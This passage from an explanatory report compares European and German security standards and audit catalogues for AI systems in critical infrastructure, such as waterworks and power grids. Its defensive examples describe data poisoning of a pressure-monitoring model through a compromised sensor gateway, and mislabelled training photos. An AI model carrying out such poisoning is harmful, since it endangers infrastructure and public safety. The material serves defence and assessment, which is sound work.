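- **Measures (clause 10).** It selects and implements protection against each type of attack.
- **Testing (clause 11).** It tests the system against poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, and combines attacks in red-team exercises, in which testers act as the attacker.
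- **Documentation (clause 12).** It records all of this and writes the security part of the instructions for use.

Clause 10 follows the wording of Article 15 closely. It has a section for each of the article's five problems, with subsections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. An assessor can go through the 25 combinations one by one. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than in most security documents. It means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. "Operator" has a wider meaning than usual and includes providers, importers and distributors, so a waterworks will find its own role under "deployer".

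The draft defines some attacks more broadly than their names suggest. Data poisoning includes the manipulation of data that a model retrieves while it runs. If a maintenance assistant looks up torque values in a folder of manuals, an attacker can poison its data by editing a manual, without touching the training set. Model poisoning includes tampering with ready-made components, which matters to suppliers that adapt someone else's model. The draft also defines an attack in which malicious code inside a model file runs when the system loads the file.

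Generative AI gets much less space. The definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection, but the section on threats to generative models has no subsections and takes up about a page at most, while data poisoning alone has about two. This may be because Article 15 does not name prompt injection. The short coverage still poorly matches what operators are buying, since LLM assistants are spreading from the office towards the control room.

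### How objective are the "objective criteria"?

According to its scope, the draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding "whether a given technical or organizational solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". For infrastructure, this is the most important sentence in the document, because the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. If the criteria are clear, an authority that checks the file two years later can reach the same verdict as the provider, instead of seeing only that the provider was satisfied.

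A provider can state a clear goal, such as that nobody should be able to change the pressure monitor's alarm threshold by feeding it false training data. It is harder to decide when a measure achieves that goal "adequately". A standard could fix a number, such as the share of poisoned records that the model must tolerate before its missed alarms rise by more than a given amount. A set of such numbers is unlikely, because the table of contents shows that the subsection on acceptance criteria, which has to cover every kind of test, takes up less than a page. The provider will probably have to set the thresholds and justify them.

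One of the draft's guiding principles is that if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Another is that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Both principles are reasonable while most defences rest on test results rather than proof, and a threshold that suits a camera would make no sense for a demand forecast. But they also allow two honest providers to test similar pressure monitors to very different levels and both conclude that they comply.

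The assumptions behind a test will therefore matter as much as its result. A monitor may resist an attacker who sees only its alarms but fail against one who has a copy of the model. The testing clause has a subsection on what the attacker is assumed to know, and the draft also has a subsection on which events in a system's life call for new tests. An operator comparing two products should ask both suppliers which attacker they assumed and whether they repeated the test after the last retraining.

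The draft may also leave a gap in coverage. The Commission requested a standard for all of Article 15(5), whose first sentence concerns attacks on system vulnerabilities in general, but the draft covers only the AI-specific part. An attacker with a stolen maintenance password can alter a model's outputs as effectively as one who poisons its data. A provider will have to show separately that it has dealt with ordinary vulnerabilities, unless another harmonised standard covers them or the provider uses the link to the Cyber Resilience Act. Annex ZA, the draft's version of Annex Z, shows how far the presumption of conformity extends.

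### The logging draft

An operator that suspects an attack needs records of what the system received and did. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the draft standard prEN 18229-1 sets detailed requirements for this logging. The draft entered the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months behind schedule, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The Commission's original request for the standard expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication date, unless the Commission extends it.

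Many of the draft's examples of events could come from a plant: a temperature reading changes, a device switches off, a connected system raises an alarm, predictions become less accurate, or the security status changes. An event can also be the absence of something expected, such as a pump not starting. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer follow the system's operation.

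How much a provider has to log depends on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That may be far longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs. Slow contamination of a water supply, for example, could take years to show up in health data.

Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so the disruption of critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to one of these. A provider could read this narrowly and leave out events that point to an outage that looks harmless. An operator that wants to investigate supply interruptions should therefore specify those events in the contract.

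The two drafts also differ in how many other standards a reader has to buy. CEN-CENELEC lists none as necessary for applying prEN 18282, while the logging draft relies on EN 18286, prEN 18228 and an international standard on AI system logging. The Commission had told the standards bodies to avoid chains of references, in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third.

### The ETSI baseline

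ETSI published a technical specification for AI cyber security, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The text began as the British government's code of practice for AI cyber security, which drew on guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. According to the techUK trade association's article *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, Britain planned to align its code with the new version.

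The specification has 13 principles, which break down into 72 provisions that an organisation can track one by one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. They follow the life of a system:

- **Design:** train staff in AI threats, build in security from the start, assess threats, and keep people responsible for the system.
- **Development:** keep an inventory of assets, secure the infrastructure and the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
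- **Deployment:** tell users how to operate the system safely and how their data will be used.
- **Maintenance:** supply security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models securely.

Most provisions come from the British code, which uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One provision requires developers that train on public data to record where the data came from and how they obtained it. They need this record because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and a developer without the record cannot tell whether a newly reported attack affects its model.

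Another provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A utility can compute the hash of the model it received and compare it with the published one. This check takes seconds and reveals whether someone swapped the file in transit, but it can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash.

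Under a third provision, developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. For a plant model that learns from new measurements every month, the definition of "major" determines how often the tests are repeated. Operators should agree on that definition with the supplier in advance, for instance by setting how much the number of missed faults must change to trigger a full retest.

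ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. Many industrial forecasts use simpler methods such as decision trees, and it is unclear whether the standard covers them, but operators can still apply its provisions to them. Vendors, integrators and operators can all use the standard, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

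The "EN" in EN 304 223 can mislead buyers because it identifies a European standard, not one that demonstrates compliance with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. A supplier that advertises compliance with the standard may have done good work, but must still show by other means that it meets Article 15 of the Act. A companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, was in development when techUK wrote.

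### ISO/IEC 27090

The European draft standard prEN 18282 adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from the ISO/IEC draft on security threats to AI systems. This makes it easier for a supplier that sells in Europe and Asia to use one threat analysis for both markets. The final ISO/IEC standard came out later, on 14 October 2026, so the supplier must check whether its wording still matches the European draft.

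ISO presents ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), as guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers the whole life of an AI system, explaining how attackers can exploit weaknesses, what the consequences may be and which measures can help. Because it contains advice and no requirements, a supplier cannot meaningfully be certified against it. A contract that demands "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090" gives the buyer little to enforce unless it names the measures.

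### One attack in three texts

Suppose a supplier provides a city waterworks with a model that monitors pressure in the mains and is retrained every month on readings from the plant's historian. An attacker has taken over the gateway that collects data from a dozen sensors and lowers their night-time readings a little further each week. After half a year, the model has learned that low pressure at night is normal, and it raises no alarm when a main begins to leak.

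Under **prEN 18282**, the supplier would start by describing how readings travel from the sensors to the training set, and would list the historian's data as an asset. It would identify the weakness (retraining on readings that nobody verifies) and the threat (someone with access to the gateway). If it judged the risk relevant, it would go through the five kinds of measure for data poisoning. The measures in this table are illustrations for the pressure monitor:

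| Kind of measure | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept only digitally signed readings; keep a fixed, verified data set in every training run |
| Detect | Compare each sensor with its neighbours and with a hydraulic model of the network |
| Respond | Stop automatic retraining and alert the waterworks |
| Resolve | Remove the false readings and retrain from the last clean data |
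| Control | Limit how far one retraining can move the alarm threshold |

It would then test the model's resistance by adding false readings to a copy of the training data and counting how many simulated leaks the retrained model misses. The file would cover the circumstances, vulnerability, threat, risk, measures and test results. The instructions for use would list what the waterworks has to do itself.

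That last item is especially important because the gateway belongs to the waterworks. The AI Act's design requirements apply to the provider, who has no control over the sensors, the telemetry network or who holds the keys to the pumping station. If the instructions only state that input data must be trustworthy, the documentation may look complete, but the attack remains just as easy.

The **ETSI baseline** divides the work differently. The British code distinguishes developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control access to data and are responsible for its integrity. The waterworks would probably be both system operator and custodian. All three would have to check and clean the data they can access, and do so again when the model learns from new data. The developer would include poisoning in its threat analysis and record the sources of the training data. The waterworks would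 keep logs and should search them for unexpected changes in behaviour, whether from drift or poisoning. It should also be able to return the system to a known good state.

The rule on recording sources fits sensor data less well, because it was written for web pages. A useful record for sensor data would include the device, its last calibration, the path the reading took and any change to the gateway's software. However, the baseline gives duties directly to the party that can lock the gateway, while the European draft can do so only through the instructions for use.

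**ISO/IEC 27090** identifies data poisoning as a threat and training data as something to protect. A developer would use it to understand how such an attack works and to choose measures, while the waterworks could use it to question the developer. The specialist website ISO27001security, on its page *ISO/IEC 27090*, repeats ISO's reminder that established cybersecurity practices remain essential. In the example, securing the gateway would have stopped the attack before any AI-specific measure was needed. Because the document is guidance, it doesn't require the developer to give anyone a record of what it did with the advice.

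Detection remains difficult under all three. Ageing pumps and growing demand also lower the pressure gradually, so the false readings resemble ordinary drift. Comparing sensors fails if the attacker controls every sensor in a district. The most reliable check may be a manual reading, taken by a technician with a calibrated gauge, that never passes through the gateway.

### What is unfinished, and what costs money

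| Text | Status in December 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for 12 January 2027 | Paid; the draft costs from €149.80 in Germany |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft; publication planned for 30 May 2027 | Paid |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published in December 2025 | Free |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026 | Paid; 204 Swiss francs |

The free preview of prEN 18282 contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The measures and acceptance criteria are in the paid text, and the final edition may change them. A supplier that has to finalise its design in early 2027 can safely adopt the sequence of steps and the list of attacks, since both follow from the AI Act. It should be more careful with individual tests and thresholds.

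The prices are low for a manufacturer, but they keep out people who only want to check a claim, such as a councillor responsible for the town's waterworks. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission acknowledges in its request for the AI standards that these may also be subject to access-to-documents requests. Once the Commission has cited the cybersecurity standard, the councillor could therefore ask for a copy instead of buying one.

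## How does an auditor attest an AI service against a criteria catalogue?

The provider of an AI service describes its security measures in writing, and an independent auditor checks whether the description is accurate and whether the measures satisfy a published list of criteria. Customers then use the auditor's report in their own risk analysis. The BSI introduced this method for cloud services in 2016 with a catalogue called C5. It added AIC4 for machine learning services in 2021, and in July 2026 it published a draft of A5, which covers AI systems in general.

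The BSI writes the criteria but takes no part in the audits. According to the BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), cloud architectures vary too much for a standard list of measures, and a national authority could hardly audit worldwide services alone. If every customer sent its own questionnaire instead, providers would answer the same questions many times, and customers would struggle to compare providers' answers.

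### From description to opinion

C5 audits follow ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts, and public accountants normally carry them out. The BSI asks for reasonable assurance, the higher of the standard's two levels. At this level, the auditor does enough testing to state with high but not absolute confidence that the provider meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less testing and reports only whether anything pointed to a serious error.

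The provider starts by writing a system description. It covers the service and its components, the criteria that apply, the controls for each criterion, any work subcontractors do, and the controls customers have to run themselves. The provider's management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable, and the auditor tests that statement. If a provider hasn't yet documented its controls well enough, the auditor can collect the information through interviews and internal records instead. ISAE 3000 calls this a direct engagement.

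A criterion sets a level of security, and each provider designs its own controls to reach it, so two services can meet the same criterion in different ways. A provider that considers a criterion inapplicable has to explain why, and the auditor decides whether the criterion doesn't apply or the provider fails to meet it.

The auditor issues an opinion rather than a certificate. For example, centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) announces that the audit firm ADVANTA issued an "unrestricted" attestation for the German hosting company's managed cloud on 12 June 2026. "Unrestricted" is a literal translation of the German term. English-speaking auditors call this an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations.

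### Design on one date, operation over a period

A Type 1 report covers whether suitable controls were in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period. Suppose a provider requires two engineers to approve every change to a model. For Type 1, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the approval step is set up. For Type 2, the auditor also selects changes made during the period and checks that each has two approvals.

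The BSI considers a Type 2 audit necessary for a meaningful judgement. It accepts Type 1 only for the first audit of a service and never several times in a row. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, used a Type 1 report for the first audit of its new European Sovereign Cloud. For Type 2, a provider needs at least six months of evidence such as logs, change records, access reviews and incident records, according to *C5 Cloud Security Attestation*, a guide by the consultancy 27kay.

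Auditors rarely check every instance of a control, and instead test a sample whose size they choose by professional judgement. A common rule of thumb is to test about 25 instances of a control that operates every day, but only one of a control that operates once a year. Samples of this size are more likely to reveal frequent failures than rare ones. If one model change in 20 lacked its second approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) of containing no faulty change. A sample of 60 would reduce this to about 5 per cent. An attacker may need only one unapproved change, so operators should check how the auditor tested the most important controls. C5 requires the report to describe the tests and their individual results.

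### When a control has failed

A deviation means that a control was missing or did not work as described. It does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. Under C5, the auditor considers asking management about the cause, assessing how the provider reacted, and checking whether the provider's own monitoring had found similar cases. The auditor also looks for other controls that make up for the failure. For example, if three model changes lacked a second approval but an automated test had kept every unsafe version from going live, the auditor may still conclude that the provider meets the criterion.

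Whatever the auditor decides, the provider must state in the report when and how it discovered each deviation (if it did so itself), whether an earlier report covered it, and when it expects to have fixed it. The auditor does not check this information. An unqualified report can therefore contain several deviations with unverified repair dates, and a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

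### C5, the foundation

C5:2020 has 17 areas, including staff, physical security, cryptography, suppliers and incident handling. Its basic criteria are the minimum for information with normal protection needs. Additional criteria cover customers with higher needs, but the provider decides whether to include them in the audit. AWS, for example, had its sovereign cloud audited against both sets. A grid company that sends control-room data to a cloud service will often need the additional criteria, so it should check which set the auditor used.

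Many AI companies rent computing power from a larger cloud provider, and C5 offers two ways to handle such subcontractors. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's controls. Under the *carve-out method*, the auditor examines only how the AI company supervises the subcontractor. The AI company chooses the method, and if it chooses the carve-out, the customer needs the subcontractor's own C5 report to learn how well the data centre is protected.

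The BSI published the revised C5:2026 on 7 April 2026. It has 168 criteria, up from 121, and splits them into sub-criteria that providers can match more precisely to their controls. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*, new topics include software containers, lists of software components, encryption that resists quantum computers, and the separation of customers from one another. The BSI also aligned the catalogue with the "substantial" level of a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services.

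Digital Policy Alert reports that auditors have to use C5:2026 for audits that start on or after 1 June 2027, while the audit firm KPMG applies the same date to the assessment period. The two readings differ for an audit that starts in July 2027 and covers the first half of that year, so a provider planning one should agree early with its auditor on which version applies. Reports based on C5:2020, like centron's, will remain common until June 2027.

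C5 is voluntary for most operators, and cloud companies that serve critical infrastructure have no general duty to obtain it (cloudmagazin, 2026). German health care is an exception. A 2024 law lets health care organisations process patient data in the cloud only if the provider has a C5 report (PwC, *The Digital Act permits the processing of health data in the cloud*, 2026). Since 1 July 2025, it has to be a Type 2 report (Rödl, *BSI C5*, 2025). A hospital that uses a cloud-based diagnostic model to process patient data therefore needs a C5 report from the provider, while a waterworks that rents a pump model can decide whether to ask for one.

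### AIC4, the addition for machine learning

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a security baseline for cloud services that use standard machine learning methods. Its criteria cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. Together they span a service's development, testing, and operation.

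Some AIC4 criteria areas are narrower than their titles suggest. The BSI's question-and-answer page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains that AIC4 deals with bias only where it affects information security, because the agency has no mandate to judge ethical questions. For explainability, the provider itself assesses whether customers need explanations of the model's outputs, and has to act only if it finds that they do. An AIC4 audit also does not establish whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

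AIC4 builds on C5 and does not repeat it. Customers usually need both reports, C5 for ordinary IT security and AIC4 for AI-specific risks. KPMG treats a valid C5 attestation as a precondition for an AIC4 audit, but the BSI accepts that providers could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable cloud catalogue.

#### One criterion, from requirement to evidence

Criterion SR-02, in the area of security and robustness, is an example of how one catalogue builds on the other. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in its risk management.

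Suppose a company rents out a model that predicts pump failures and retrains it every month on its customers' vibration data. To meet SR-02, it sets up a quarterly review in which its security team goes through a list of attacks, rates the risk of each, and assigns a measure and a deadline to every serious one. An auditor could look for this evidence:

| Subject | Type 1: on one date | Type 2: over six months |
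|---|---|---|
| Attack list | A list that includes poisoning, evasion and data extraction | Updates after researchers reported new attacks |
| Quarterly review | A written procedure that names the participants | Signed minutes of both reviews |
| Measure against poisoning | A check that rejects implausible readings before retraining | Records from a sample of retraining runs in which the check operated |
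| Deadlines | A responsible person and a date for each measure | Measures completed on time, or a recorded reason for the delay |

Missing minutes from the second review are a deviation, but the auditor might still consider the criterion met if emails and change records prove that the team did the work.

None of this evidence shows how many false readings the model can receive before it starts to miss failing pumps. The company could hold every review on time and still have a fragile model. The BSI calls it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness at all. AIC4 therefore requires the provider to disclose in the report what kind of robustness its service has, to what extent it ensures that robustness, and what the limits are. If the pump company discloses that it tested the model only against random sensor noise, the waterworks knows that the model's resistance to a deliberate attack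 is still untested.

AIC4 is also becoming outdated. The BSI wrote it mainly for methods such as decision-tree ensembles and deep neural networks, used for tasks like classifying images or processing text and speech. It did not focus on federated learning, in which a group of organisations such as hospitals trains a model jointly, or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The catalogue also predates the spread of LLM assistants. SR-02 is general enough for a provider to add prompt injection to its list of attacks, but customers should check that the provider has done so. The BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly.

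### Who has an attestation, and what it costs

C5 reports are common among large cloud companies. AWS's 2025 Type 2 report alone covers 183 services. Nobody has an official count of AIC4 audits, because providers do not have to report them to the BSI. Deutsche Telekom is a rare public example. Its cloud business, T Cloud Public, describes the company's AI portfolio as one of the first in Germany to undergo an AIC4 audit.

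AIC4's low profile is not surprising, because it is voluntary and its future is uncertain, whereas German health law creates demand for C5 reports. AIC4 also adds to the cost of a C5 audit, which is already a common complaint. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, a German technology news report, describes the C5 procedure as extensive, expensive and manageable mainly for established companies, and says the 2026 version does not remedy this. KPMG, which sells services in this field, also expects the new version to require more testing.

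Large providers can spread the cost. Many already undergo SOC 2 audits, an American scheme for service companies, and the BSI encourages them to combine these with C5 so that they can use the same records for both. A ten-person company with a good pump model usually has no such audits. It can refer to its cloud provider's C5 report for the data centre, but still has to pay an auditor to examine its own controls. A waterworks that insists on both reports may exclude the specialists it would most like to hire. For a system that only helps to schedule maintenance, it could instead write the most relevant criteria into the contract and ask for the test results.

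### A5, the draft for AI systems in general

AIC4 covers only cloud services, so it doesn't apply to an operator that trains a model and runs it on its own servers. The AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5) could close this gap. According to the security consultancy usd's *A5* (2026), the new framework addresses everyone involved in supplying or using AI, including providers, operators and the people who oversee AI systems.

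The BSI released A5 in early July 2026 as a German-only "Community Draft" and accepted comments until 31 August. The July text still appeared to be the latest version in early December. Its first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use. The audit method follows C5 and ISAE 3000, so the description, the tests and the report should look familiar to companies that already have a C5 attestation.

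Auditors can use a baseline for every kind of AI to ask the same questions about a chatbot and a leak detector. But such a general baseline can't specify how many leaks a detector may miss. More specific modules would have to set such limits, or the provider would have to propose and justify its own, as it probably will under the European draft prEN 18282.

usd expects A5 to be particularly relevant for companies preparing for the EU AI Act, and KPMG advertises AIC4 in similar terms. An attestation can provide useful evidence for the technical documentation. But neither catalogue is a harmonised standard, and the supplier of a high-risk system still has to carry out the conformity assessment.

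### What is left to the operator

An attestation covers the supplier's service, not how an operator uses it. The auditor of the pump model does not visit the waterworks or check whether the model suits its 40-year-old pumps, whether staff respond to the warnings, or whether the plant can run safely when the service is down. The BSI states that a report alone does not prove that a service is robust or reliable enough for a particular application, and that customers bear the remaining risks.

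The report lists some of the operator's work, because C5 requires the system description to include the controls that the provider assumes its customers have. For rented servers, these typically include installing security updates for the operating system. For the pump model, they might include protecting the passwords and the gateway that sends the vibration data. The supplier's good report does not protect the waterworks if it neglects these controls.

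A provider has to publish its availability and repair times and mark any averages that are not binding in individual cases, but the auditor gives no opinion on the figures. The contract may weaken these figures further. *Enterprise Trust*, the terms for a language model service from Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, covers some models from outside companies such as Anthropic and Google. Outages at those companies do not count against the promised availability, and the companies may process customer data anywhere in the world. An office can probably accept such terms for drafting letters, but a control room that uses the service during faults needs a fallback.

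Operators that care where their data goes can also consult a separate BSI catalogue, C3A. It covers sovereignty, such as which country's law applies to the provider, and assumes that the provider meets C5, according to Computer Weekly's *BSI C3A*.

The operator may have little recourse if the auditor makes a mistake, because the auditor works for the provider and can limit its liability by contract. C5 therefore requires the report to mention any such agreement. The BSI does not review C5 and AIC4 reports. It advises customers to request them at the start and then regularly, for example every year, and to analyse them in depth. A model retrained monthly changes a dozen times between annual reports, so the operator should also require notice of major changes and the results of the tests that followed them.

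## How is a single AI application tested against a catalogue?

The developer or an assessor describes the application, works out what harm it could do, sets targets that would keep the harm acceptable, and collects evidence that the application meets them. The test covers one application in one setting, whereas an AIC4 audit examines a cloud service for all its customers at once.

The most detailed public catalogue of this kind is Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023). It is a translation of a German text from July 2021, so the method predates both the AI Act and the spread of LLM assistants. It covers machine learning in general, from decision trees to neural networks. Developers can use it to prepare their documentation, and assessors can use it to check that documentation or plan their own tests.

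### From description to targets

Suppose a grid company photographs its high-voltage lines with drones. A model searches the photos for cracked insulators, the glass or porcelain parts that separate the live cable from the tower. It marks each tower as sound, defective or unclear, and inspectors look only at the defective and unclear ones.

The company first writes a short profile of the application that states its task, its inputs and outputs, its operating environment, the role of people, the uses for which it is unsuitable, and whether the model keeps learning in service. The company also draws a boundary around the application to define what will be tested. The software that checks the camera and matches each photo to a tower belongs inside because the model's results depend on it, while the software that plans the drone's route can stay outside. Mistakes in drawing the boundary are serious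 because nobody tests what lies beyond it.

Next, the company rates how much protection the application needs in each of six dimensions as low, medium or high, based on the damage a failure could cause. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for basic IT security. The ratings below for the inspection system are illustrative.

| Dimension | What could go wrong | Possible rating |
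|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The system treats some people worse than others | Low: it judges equipment |
| Autonomy and control | People can't question or overrule the model | Medium: inspectors never see the towers marked sound |
| Transparency | Nobody can trace or explain a result | Medium: engineers must be able to investigate a missed crack |
| Reliability | The model makes mistakes or reacts badly to poor photos | High: a missed crack can bring down a cable |
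| Safety and security | A fault or an attack causes injury or financial loss | High: a fallen cable can start a fire |
| Data protection | Personal or business data leak | Medium: photos show gardens and weak points of the grid |

A dimension rated low normally needs no further work, which saves time but makes the first rating very important. Reliability can never be rated low because, Poretschkin and colleagues argue, a random number generator could replace any application whose mistakes did not matter.

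For each remaining dimension, the company analyses the risks, sets objectives, and turns these into criteria that someone else can check, with numbers where possible. It then documents its measures, grouped into data, model, surrounding system and operation, and uses them to argue that it has met the criteria. Each measure requires a document, a test report, a description of a process, or a combination of these.

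### The security dimension on a power line

Safety and security share one dimension. The rating is high if the application can injure people it interacts with, or if a malfunction can cause "very high" financial damage. It is medium if the damage is "high" and the application can't directly injure anyone. The catalogue doesn't define either damage level in euros. The grid company could argue for medium, because an application that sorts photos can't directly injure anyone, or for high, because a missed crack could lead to a fire. With either rating, the company has to work through the dimension's three risk areas.

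For functional safety, the company lists what could go wrong around the model, including foreseeable misuse. For example, the lens could fog up, the software could file a photo under the wrong tower, or a crew could use the system on wooden poles, which it was not trained on. The company then states and justifies how much damage it accepts and how often.

Suppose 40 towers develop a dangerous crack each year, and one missed crack in 50 brings down a cable before the next inspection. If the model misses 5 per cent of the cracks, it misses two a year, and these misses bring down a cable about once in 25 years. The company has to explain why that risk is acceptable and show that the model misses no more than 5 per cent. Even if the model finds every crack in the test, the company needs 59 cracked insulators to be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).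 At 40 cracks a year, collecting them takes about a year and a half.

The company also defines a response to each fault it wants to catch. Some responses keep the system running, such as having the drone retake a blurred photo. Others put the system into a safe state. If the camera has lost its calibration, for example, the system stops sorting and sends all the photos from that flight to the inspectors. Testers have to trigger these faults on purpose, and a final test under real conditions has to cover all of them before the system goes into service.

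A high rating adds one requirement, a stop function that overrides everything else and stays active until someone explicitly resets it. Poretschkin and colleagues adapted this rule from a standard for industrial robots. Stopping a photo sorter is easy, but it leaves the inspectors with thousands of unsorted pictures, so the company has to tell its staff what a shutdown entails.

The catalogue covers attacks under integrity and availability. Suppose the company retrains the model on labelled photos that contractors upload. Someone with a stolen contractor password could label cracked insulators of one make as sound until the model no longer flags them. The company has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do, set thresholds for the expected damage, and specify who may see or change which data, how often and why. It also has to limit the number of queries to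 the model or explain why no limit is needed.

The catalogue suggests 15 measures here, and most are ordinary IT security, such as checksums, encryption, backups, access rights, logging and an ISMS based on ISO/IEC 27001. Several come from C5. A checksum would not stop the attack in the example, because the false labels arrive through a valid account. A second person who checks a sample of the new labels would be more likely to stop it, and the company can add its own measures.

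Only one of the 15 measures, which concerns sudden floods of requests, calls for a test. Documents and process descriptions are enough for the other 14. In functional safety, seven of 14 measures call for tests. Poretschkin and colleagues placed evasion attacks, such as fooling the model with an altered image, under the reliability dimension because the weakness lies in the model itself. A customer who asks a supplier only for the "safety and security" part of an assessment will therefore miss the tests that are most specific to AI.

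The remaining risk area covers change over time. The company decides how often to review its protection, who follows research on new attacks, and which events, such as a switch to plastic insulators or a different camera, require an adjustment.

### The overall verdict

After assessing each dimension, the assessor classifies the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. In the last step, the assessor weighs the dimensions against each other and can accept a missed target if the gap stays within reasonable limits and cannot be closed without creating problems in another dimension.

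For example, keeping every drone photo at full resolution helps with retraining and with investigating missed cracks, but anyone who stole the archive would learn where the grid is currently weak. The company might keep only the photos of defects and accept that the model improves more slowly. The assessor has to justify such a choice in writing because no formula can determine it.

An application can pass before it goes into operation, because at that stage the assessor judges only whether the planned processes would be sufficient. Like a C5 Type 1 report, a pass at this stage doesn't show that anyone follows those processes, so a later assessment has to check that.

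### Two trials with an art installation

Few people have published a complete account of using the catalogue. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied it to RIOT, an interactive film that changes with the viewer's facial expression. A webcam photographs the viewer, and a small neural network with 15,640 parameters classifies the face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The researchers chose this system because its code was public and well documented, although its developers no longer worked on it.

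The assessors rated four dimensions as medium risk. They rated transparency and "safety and security" as low risk because a wrong guess about a viewer's mood injures nobody and costs little. They then examined reliability and fairness in detail, and the system failed on both. Its reliability would have been certifiable with better documentation and robustness tests. Its fairness was further from certifiable because the developers had never defined which groups to compare or how to measure differences between them.

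In the trial, Autischer and colleagues also found the catalogue thorough but slow, partly because nearly identical questions recur in different places. It deals with documents and never directly with code, and offers little guidance on answering its questions. They praised its opening overview of the system and its clear separation of the model from the software around it.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) tested a rebuilt model because nobody maintained the original software, so its faults could be recorded but not fixed. The rebuilt model matched the published performance of the original. The first check showed that the training and test data contained too little information on ethnicity and age to assess fairness. The researchers switched to data with these labels and tested again, which revealed uneven performance and further gaps in the documentation. They fixed these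 too. The improved model was more accurate and met the criteria in both dimensions.

The second trial is good evidence that the catalogue can guide development, but weak evidence that a pass should mean much to an outsider, because the same team built the system, chose the targets and graded the result. Neither trial examined safety and security, because that dimension was rated low, so the parts of the catalogue that matter most to a grid company remain untested in these studies. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue can help a provider prepare for the AI Act but cannot replace harmonised standards.

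### A ready-made list for banks

The missing guidance on how to answer is less of a problem in a catalogue for a single sector. The BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks. It has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, transparency and fairness, according to the consultancy d-fine's publication of the same name. An opening questionnaire selects the relevant criteria, and each criterion comes with a test method, tools and legal references.

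A bank that tests a fraud detector starts with a finished list and removes what doesn't apply, whereas a user of the Fraunhofer catalogue derives the criteria from a risk analysis. The list makes it harder to overlook an awkward topic and easier to compare two banks. But it leaves out unusual risks that nobody thought of when writing it, which a separate risk analysis might catch.

The BSI wrote the catalogue in English so that banks and insurers across the EU could use it to prepare for the AI Act, and published a study alongside it. A companion catalogue for generative AI in public administration is available only in German, according to usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. Researchers at TU Wien made an early attempt at a requirements catalogue for critical infrastructure in 2023.

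### Measuring the training data

A model's test results depend heavily on its training data. The BSI covers the quality of this data in a separate catalogue, QUAIDAL, which it published in draft in the summer of 2025. The AI Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, among other things, but contains no method for measuring this. QUAIDAL turns these requirements into building blocks, then measures, and finally metrics and methods, according to Computer & Automation's *Methodological Guide to Data Quality in AI Systems*. heise online's *Data quality* counts ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods in the catalogue.

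Representativeness is one of the ten criteria. To achieve it, developers record as many relevant characteristics of the real-world population as possible, weight subgroups deliberately, and make sure the data cover rare combinations. The grid company could check its coverage by sorting its photos by insulator material (three kinds), season (four) and lighting (three), which gives 36 combinations. If it requires at least 50 photos of each combination and has that many for 27 of them, its coverage is 27/36, or 75 per cent.

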